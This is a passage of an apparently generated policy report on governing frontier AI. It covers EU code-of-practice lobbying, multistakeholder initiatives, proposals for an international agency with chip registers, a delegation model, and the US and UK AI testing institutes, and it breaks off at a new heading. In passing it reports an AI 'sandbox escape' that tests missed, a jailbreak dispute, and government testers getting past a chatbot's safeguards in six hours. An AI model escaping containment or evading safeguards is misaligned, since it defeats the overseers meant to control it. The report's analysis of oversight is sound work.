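Developers had an extra way to influence the text. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs because it considered them the code's "main addressees", and the European Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, cites participants who said they never received the minutes. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but some sources spoke on the record.

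Those sources describe meetings in which most participants could do little but watch. They submitted questions in advance through an app, where others voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

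By then the text had changed in ways the companies wanted. The second draft separated "systemic" risks, which developers had to address, from additional risks they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged on the second list, and the third draft put it there. On copyright, a duty to check datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to find out about them. According to Fortune (2025), current and former EU lawmakers complained that the third draft presented obligations in the Act as "entirely voluntary".

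The last round of drafting made some parts of the code less demanding and others more so. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code. Some of the reduction was tidying, but Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) identifies commitments that were dropped, including one to research stronger protection against model theft. The copyright chapter became much more demanding, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

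This is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated their lobbying, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused each change. The chairs may have agreed with the companies' legal argument that parts of the draft went beyond the Act. Google also complained that the process was unfair because other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but they didn't spend far more time with the drafters.

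Companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would refuse, months before there was a final text. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that European officials had come to judge the code by how many big American companies signed it, and that this gave those companies leverage over its content. It also says that the Commission showed the latest version to a few leading US companies but not to the other participants. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official.

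The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Cohere signed the code, but its chief executive later objected to the American laboratories' plan to write their own standards. A smaller company may find it easier to accept rules that its rivals influenced but didn't write.

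The code gets its force from the AI Act, because the people who drafted it had no power to inspect a model or fine a developer. Its signatories now meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Civil society groups can't sign a code for developers, so the companies still have a regular forum, which most other participants have lost.

### Forty initiatives and their results

Other industries have had multistakeholder bodies for much longer, usually without legal backing. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 that set international standards, including Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with online privacy and free expression. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, based the study on ten years of work.

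The researchers read the complaints procedures of all 40 initiatives and the monitoring rules of the ten oldest and ten newest. They also looked for evidence that the 20 oldest had improved people's lives. In earlier fieldwork, they had interviewed 129 people in Cameroon and the Philippines at workplaces or in communities that an initiative covered. They invited all 40 initiatives to check the data, and 21 responded.

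Nearly every initiative had both companies and civil society groups on its main decision-making body. Only 13% of those that disclosed their membership included the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers living near a mine, and those people never had a majority.

Enforcement was weak. Most of the initiatives whose monitoring rules the researchers read did not require unannounced inspections. Thirteen of the 40 had no complaints procedure of their own, and only seven of the other 27 published the outcomes of particular complaints. Companies could drag out the process by disputing a finding, or leave if they didn't want to fix the problem. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for building trust and trying out ideas, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

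The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It judged many initiatives by their written rules, and an initiative may behave better or worse than its rules suggest. Its broad conclusions also have exceptions. The Ethical Trading Initiative, one of the 40 initiatives studied, pointed out that the label "multistakeholder" covers very different organisations. *Response to MSI Integrity report*, from ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, cites a library of more than 700 studies on the effects of such standards and similar schemes. It says that standards have helped small farmers earn more and preserved tree cover, but accepts that they are limited in what they can do for human rights on their own.

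The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* objects to the "faulty premise" that multistakeholder initiatives were meant to replace governments permanently. Bennett Freeman, who helped found or lead four of these initiatives, similarly says in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that they were a first step where governments could not or would not act. He also admits serious flaws in all four, such as the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board.

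These defences of the initiatives are fair, but they don't support letting a voluntary multistakeholder body govern frontier AI by itself. Even the defenders say the initiatives should work alongside regulation.

MSI Integrity prefers schemes that workers design and can legally enforce. In the Fair Food Program, which Florida tomato pickers started, large buyers sign binding contracts not to buy from farms that the programme has suspended. Hospitals and banks could sign similar contracts not to buy models that a multistakeholder body had rejected. These contracts would give the body some power without a new statute, but no power over developers that give their models away.

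### Choosing the participants

It is clear whom a body for tomato pickers should represent, but frontier AI could affect almost everyone, so someone has to decide who speaks for patients, translators or the possible victims of an engineered virus. At the IETF, participants volunteer, and many have employers who pay for their time. ICANN's constituencies pick their own representatives, but somebody first had to decide which constituencies would exist. For Europe's code, the AI Office appointed the chairs and approved the participants.

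Civil society groups usually stand in for the wider public, but nobody elects them and they often disagree. A group that fears human extinction and one that fears biased welfare decisions may want a developer to spend its safety budget on different things. MSI Integrity suggests starting with the people whom a decision affects most, which works better for a mine than for a chatbot. Choosing members of the public by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, would avoid having to decide which organisations speak for the public, but the people chosen would need time to learn the subject.

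Participants in a multistakeholder body also need enough staff and time to contribute. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow Europe's entire drafting process, often with short deadlines. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all those groups combined. Critics quoted in Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) complained that speed and technical difficulty kept people out even when they were allowed to take part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in the European committee that writes technical standards under the AI Act, where academics and civil society can join but most members come from industry.

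A levy on developers could help by paying for participants' time, travel and technical advisers. The body could also publish drafts early enough for small organisations to read them, and give every group the same access to the drafters. A charity would still know less than OpenAI about OpenAI's own model, but it could hire an expert who knew what to ask.

Requiring consensus makes strict rules harder to adopt. If no rule exists yet, a company that doesn't want one only has to keep objecting, while supporters must win it over. MSI Integrity found that civil society groups often needed corporate support for major reforms, and that delay used up their limited resources. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting of the European code, while other groups stayed because they feared it would be even weaker without them.

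The IETF can overrule a stubborn objector because its chairs are judging whether a technical problem has a good answer. A developer might object to a three-month test because a competitor will overtake it, and it may be right about that. A chair cannot resolve this dispute with engineering knowledge, because it is about how much delay the public's safety is worth.

A legislature can make stalling less attractive by deciding in advance what happens if the participants fail to agree. It could, for example, apply a strict rule until they settle on a better one. Under the EU's milder approach in the AI Act, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had not been ready or good enough by August 2025.

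## The case for an international agency

Even a strict default rule in the EU's AI Act would cover only models that reach the European market. Someone in a country with no AI law can use a model to design a virus or attack a hospital, and the victims may live in a country that regulates AI well. Supporters of an international agency conclude that no government can protect its citizens just by regulating its own companies.

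Competition between countries adds to the problem. Suppose the United States and China would each accept three months of safety tests before every release if the other did the same. Neither wants to wait alone, because its companies would lose three months to their rivals, so neither waits. A signed promise won't help much if each side expects the other to cheat. An agency that could inspect both would give each evidence that the other was keeping its word. It would also address the objection that an American regulator would make the United States lose ground to China.

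A smaller country could also undercut the rest. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) warns of a "compute haven" whose lax safety rules would attract developers, much as a tax haven's low rates attract companies.

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to regulate, so an international agency may be their only way to influence the companies whose models their hospitals and banks use. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. These figures also suggest that an agency would have little to inspect if neither the United States nor China joined, while an agreement between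 those two alone would cover about 90% of that computing power.

### Four models

An international body could do several quite different jobs, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups into four models. Ho and Barnhart's co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Model | Main task | Existing example | Main weakness |
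|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission on Frontier AI** | Bring experts to an agreed view of AI's benefits and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | There is little research to draw on, and governments may politicise the work |
| **Advanced AI Governance Organisation** | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology, and countries may not join |
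| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | It may spread dangerous models, and many countries lack the skills and infrastructure to use safe ones |
| **AI Safety Project** | Do safety research on a very large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Developers may refuse access to their models, and the project may draw safety researchers away from them |

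Only the Governance Organisation would set rules for developers, and Ho and colleagues describe several ways it could check compliance. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could also examine whether each country has good regulations and enforces them, or send inspectors into data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive.

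The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits national authorities such as the FAA, but it doesn't certify airliners itself. A similar body for AI would leave each release decision to a national regulator and check whether the regulator was doing its job.

Countries would need a reason to accept this. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could refuse to import AI from a country the organisation hadn't certified, or that only members could have access to advanced models and computing power. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many non-member countries follow its standards anyway. It publishes a blacklist, and countries on it find it harder to do business with foreign banks.

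Access to a Collaborative's models could reward countries for joining a Governance Organisation, but the most useful models would often be the most dangerous. A model that could repair the software of every hospital in Kenya could also attack that software. The Collaborative would therefore have to refuse some of the countries it was supposed to help, or offer them models well behind the frontier.

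### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade and environmental treaties, and found good arguments both for and against centralisation.

A central body can be powerful enough to influence treaties outside its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Without a central body, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace the chemicals that damaged it with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to amend the protocol to cover them. AI could produce a similar conflict if one body promoted free, downloadable models for poorer countries while another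 tried to keep dangerous models off the internet.

A single body is also easier to attend. Tanner and colleagues count a G7 summit, three overlapping UN gatherings in Geneva and a large conference in Shanghai within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026. The United States can send someone to all of them, but a small country or a charity probably can't.

However, a central body takes years to create and may be hard to reform. It also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, governments may lose interest in trying again. Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules, since strict rules keep countries out and loose rules achieve little. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement avoided most binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it has since left twice.

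Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. That favours an agency with a narrow remit. Governments that disagree about copyright, censorship and facial recognition might still agree that nobody should train a model that helps amateurs make viruses.

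### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Sam Altman's preferred model, has a fairly narrow subject. Under its statute, which took effect in 1957, it promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to keep anyone from using its help for military purposes. Countries that want reactors or medical isotopes therefore have a reason to join, and 178 had joined when Belfield wrote.

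IAEA inspectors get most of their rights from safeguards agreements that countries sign because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's statute does not let inspectors enter any country they choose.

A safeguards agreement works much like a financial audit. The country declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of where it is. Inspectors visit the declared sites, compare the accounts with what they find, take measurements, and leave cameras and seals to record what happens between visits. They check whether enough material for a bomb is missing. For plutonium, the IAEA sets that quantity at 8 kilograms.

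An audit of declared material can miss a secret programme. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s, but they learned how far the country had got towards a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who informs a board of 35 countries. The board tells the offending country to correct the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order.

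The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The board had reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can alert other governments, but it is up to them to stop a determined government.

Two features of this system fit AI badly. National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a nuclear power station may open, so the IAEA's example offers little guidance on decisions about releasing AI models. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five countries with vetoes on the UN Security Council to accept the inspections it requires of other members, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The same exemption for AI would excuse the United States and China, where almost all the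 frontier developers are. An AI agency would have to begin with those two countries, and either could veto any punishment.

### What inspectors would count

A trained model is harder for inspectors to track than plutonium because it is a computer file that a thief can copy in minutes. Belfield accepts this and proposes that inspectors monitor the training process instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a data centre that may use as much electricity as a city, and both are hard to hide.

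He builds his plan from four institutions, which could develop gradually over years or decades.

1. **National regulation.** A developer would notify its government before any training run above a set amount of computing power. Later, it might need permission to start.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would bring the national rules into line, check that countries and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI.
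3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This would do for chips roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities.

Chips are the easiest part to count. Belfield estimates that only about one in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter, and several steps in making them depend on one to three companies. Each advanced chip could have a unique number in an international register, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Auditors would visit randomly selected data centres to check that the chips were where their owners said.

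They could also check chips from a distance. A computer would send a coded challenge to a chip and time the response. If someone had smuggled the chip from Europe to China, the reply would take slightly too long. A different challenge could show whether supposedly idle chips were busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing what they were computing.

This last feature matters because companies and governments both have secrets to protect. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no system for verifying compliance. Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

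His method suits promises that can be stated in chips or computing power, such as not training anything above a certain size for six months. It is much less useful for deciding whether a finished model is safe. The dispute in June was about what one jailbreak let people do, not how many chips Anthropic had used to train Fable, so even a perfect register of chips would not have helped settle it. AI has no threshold equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium, because training compute gives only a rough idea of how dangerous a model is.

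Like the threshold in the FRONTIER bill, that rough guide would get worse with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Belfield says his proposals would be much harder to justify if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke the link between computing power and capability.

The plan also relies on chip-producing countries to withhold chips from governments that break the rules. Belfield expected American export controls to tighten, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the previous rules allowed, to approved customers in China. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, and every success would make access to American ones less valuable.

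Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop Britain and Japan from undercutting the United States, but it couldn't tell the US government what was happening in Chinese data centres, which American opponents of regulation say is their main worry.

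### The proposals of 2026

In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In 2026, Altman called for an international forum led by the United States.

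American leadership would be practical, since most of the companies and computing power are in the United States. But foreign governments may hesitate to join a forum led by the country that cut off their access to Fable in June. The forum would make the French hospital safer from another order cutting off access only if its rules also bound the US government.

OpenAI has also called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown. This job suits such a body better than approving releases, because a company or country that secretly kept going could gain a great deal, so everyone else would want inspections. An international body would also avoid a weakness in Hassabis's plan, since his American Standards Body could hardly slow down a Chinese laboratory. OpenAI has an interest in this proposal too, because the companies now in front would probably stay there if everyone slowed down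 together.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, draws a comparison with the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen jurisdictions, including the United States and China. They agree on standards by consensus, apply them through their own laws and review one another's progress. Each year the board lists the banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

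An AI version of the Financial Stability Board could list the frontier developers and agree on how countries should test their models. Governments could set it up without a treaty, which makes it more realistic than an AI version of the IAEA. But the Financial Stability Board can't fine a bank or force a member to adopt its standards. It has worked partly because finance ministers had just watched a crisis spread from one country's banks to everyone else's. Governments haven't yet had a similar experience with AI, and if they waited for one before creating a board, it would come too late.

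Carney was also among the first to sign the appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, during the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the total at 26 countries, not including the United States or China. The total later passed 30.

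The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include compulsory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
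- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The text is more cautious than its title. The leaders ask companies to make testing compulsory, though only governments can do that. The institution they want to explore could call countries to a meeting when a model became dangerous, but the text doesn't mention any power to inspect data centres or stop releases. The wording was probably softened to win so many signatures, as Cihon and colleagues would have predicted. It still commits a varied group of governments to the idea that somebody independent should test frontier models, and several of them can now write that into their own laws.

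Some of this work has continued in smaller groups. In November, Norway and Britain, which was not among the first signatories, agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The UN panel and the climate panel

The United Nations already has a body similar to the Commission on Frontier AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, with a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

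The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Tanner and colleagues, it finds that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods of controlling agents lag behind. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

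Like Collingridge, the panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on, but it doesn't tell governments how to resolve this. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel can't impose rules, and it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

People often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. The IPCC is much larger. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Much less research has been published on AI's risks, and companies hold some of the most important evidence internally.

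The two also differ in how they involve governments. Scientists draft the IPCC's reports, then government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any change must be consistent with the scientists' full report. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later, but delegates can remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. The UN's AI experts publish their findings without such negotiation, so they can report every year and speak more plainly, but governments can ignore them more easily.

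### The Geneva Dialogue and China's organisation

Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The preparations revealed a disagreement that any international agency would have to deal with. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was building their own countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The IAEA's founders faced a similar division and responded by offering help with nuclear power alongside inspections. An AI agency that offered poorer countries only inspections would probably attract few of them.

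China is trying harder to meet that demand. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, China's state news agency reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026). President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026).

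Xinhua says the organisation will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to test models, inspect data centres or penalise anyone. So far it looks more like the Collaborative than the IAEA. It could still matter for safety if its members adopted common standards, particularly because they include China, which did not join the September appeal. But governments that distrust Beijing may not want to share security information with an organisation based in Shanghai.

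### The American position

The Trump administration has opposed giving international bodies authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts at centralised control. The United States sent only a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave dozens of international organisations, including the IPCC. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump promoted "Super Intelligence" in September while other leaders at the UN asked for safeguards.

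The administration does work with other governments on supply chains. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The group's declaration is not binding and doesn't cover model testing. Several members, including Germany and the Netherlands, also signed the September appeal. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica, signed the appeal and helped found China's organisation, which suggests many governments would rather not choose between the two powers.

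Pax Silica could become a foundation for Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, since it already brings together countries that make chips and countries that want them. The United States would first have to let outsiders check its own companies. Until it does, international inspectors will have no right to enter the data centres where most frontier models are trained.

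## Whether governments can match the companies' technical knowledge

The right to enter a data centre is of little use to an inspector who can't judge the model running there. Every design that gives a public body a say in whether a model is released depends on that body learning enough to decide well, and people who know both government and industry disagree about whether it can.

Some think governments can't hire the experts in time, because AI companies pay more and their models change quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes people who can properly test frontier models as the scarcest resource, and finds that expertise is becoming concentrated in private companies.

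Others think governments have barely tried to match the companies' knowledge. They argue that governments lack money and a right to examine the models, and that a legislature can supply both. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI partly agrees, since it wants a stronger CAISI.

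### When to let the expert decide

Political scientists have a standard model of this choice. *Delegating Powers* (1999), by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, uses a version of it to explain when Congress writes detailed laws and when it leaves the details to an agency. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), by Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz, examines how far the model's conclusions depend on its assumptions. A simplified version is enough for AI.

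Suppose someone has to set the strictness of a new model's safeguards on a numerical scale. The best setting depends on how dangerous the model is. Officials know the average best setting for models of this kind, but the best setting for this one may be well above or below that average, with a variance of *s*². The harm to the public equals the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the best one, so a mistake twice as large does four times the damage.

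Officials who know nothing more do best by choosing the average, which gives an expected loss of *s*². An expert who knows exactly how dangerous the model is, but whose aims differ from the public's by *b*, always chooses a setting *b* steps from the best one, for a loss of *b*². The public should therefore delegate when *b*² is smaller than *s*². If *s*² is 9, it gains by trusting any expert whose aims are fewer than 3 steps from its own. The less officials know, the more bias they should accept in an expert. This is the formal version of the case for Hassabis's Standards Body.

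But an agency could run its own tests and remove a share *k* of the variance. It would also have its own bias, *a*, perhaps because the president wanted a quick release or because officials feared being blamed for a disaster. Because the agency's testing errors average zero, its expected loss would be the remaining variance plus the square of its bias.

| Who decides | Cost to the public | If *s*² = 9, *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 1 |
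|---|---|---|
| Officials without tests | *s*² | 9 |
| An agency with its own testers | (1 − *k*)*s*² + *a*² | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 |
| An expert body | *b*² | *b*² |

The expert body is now the better choice only if *b* is below about 2.35, the square root of 5.5. A body with a bias of 2.5 would still be better than uninformed officials but worse than an agency that could resolve half its uncertainty.

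By the same formula, an agency's testers would have to remove more than two-thirds of the variance for the agency to do better than an expert body with a bias of 2, which means a loss of 4 for the public. If the expert body's bias were 1.5, they would have to remove about 86%. If the expert body is no more biased than the agency, better testing can't make the agency the better choice.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that the expert knows everything, but OpenAI's own tests missed the behaviour that led to July's sandbox escape. If the expert body removes only 80% of the variance, its loss rises to 1.8 + *b*², and the largest bias worth accepting falls from 2.35 to about 1.92.

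The model also treats *k* as something the agency controls. In practice, an agency learns much of what it knows from developers. Those with something to hide have the most reason not to cooperate, so the agency may know least about the companies it most needs to understand.

Squaring the distance treats excessive caution and excessive laxity as equally harmful. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that refuses too many coding requests, but not for an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic. The mathematical model also leaves out delay and assumes that the public has a single preferred setting.

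Finally, officials might ask the expert for advice and keep the decision themselves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, explains why they couldn't simply correct for an adviser's known bias. If a company always recommended safeguards two steps too loose and expected officials to add two steps, it would exaggerate further. Officials can therefore trust only rough advice, and it gets rougher as the adviser's aims move away from theirs. Having their own testers would let officials check the advice.

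### CAISI's money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain's institute pays its ordinary staff up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At that rate, the full $10 million would cover 51 salaries, with almost nothing left for computing power.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew both. Roll Call reported that he accepted nobody yet knew the right figure for the funding or the cap. If the cap stays low, extra money won't let CAISI hire many more of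 these experts.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns lasted four days in April before the White House pushed him out over his past at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July without giving a reason, according to International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by early November CAISI had lost other staff and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that it still had no permanent head.

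Neither money nor access would have kept Burns in the job. Few people learn to test frontier models without working at or close to an AI company, so a government that treats this experience as disqualifying will struggle to recruit at any salary.

Outsiders can't easily judge how good CAISI's testers are. In 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, which other researchers could criticise. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The administration later refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had made in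 September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Security may justify withholding a test that a hacker could learn from, but it doesn't explain why CAISI can't publish even a general assessment.

Access seems to have been a smaller problem. CAISI tested Fable's new safeguards before Anthropic restored the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public launch. But both companies were then trying to satisfy the government so that they could offer a model to the public, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate.

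### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain offers the best evidence that a government can hire people with the necessary technical knowledge. Its AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. ABC News puts the budget of CAISI, the American counterpart, at about an eighth of the British institute's, though nearly all frontier developers are American.

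The institute recruits people without matching the companies' pay. According to The Star, many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some described the job as a government "tour of duty". Most people who see the job that way will eventually leave, so the institute will have to keep replacing them. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have founded similar institutes, and they may soon be competing for the same small group of people willing to work for less.

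The institute's testers have found weaknesses that the companies missed. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. They needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. They report the gaps to the developer, which tries to fix them. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

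The AI Security Institute has also published research that no single developer is well placed to do. It compared models from different companies and found that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator could use that figure to estimate how long restricting a closed model would keep a dangerous skill from becoming widely available.

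This is strong evidence against the claim that only the companies can understand these models. It is weaker evidence that a public team can decide whether a model should be released, because finding a flaw in a model's safeguards is much easier than showing that no serious flaws remain.

Accounts differ on how much AI companies tell the AI Security Institute. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the training data and records. An inspector would most want that data and those records after a model behaved unexpectedly.

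Whether Britain built its technical expertise in time depends on the standard. Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it took about two and a half years to reach its present size, while AI companies released several generations of models. But the next government to build such an institute will have Britain's example to copy.

The institute's leadership has also changed. An interim director was in charge in May. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Britain, however, kept increasing the institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s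 ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October.

### What METR gets to see

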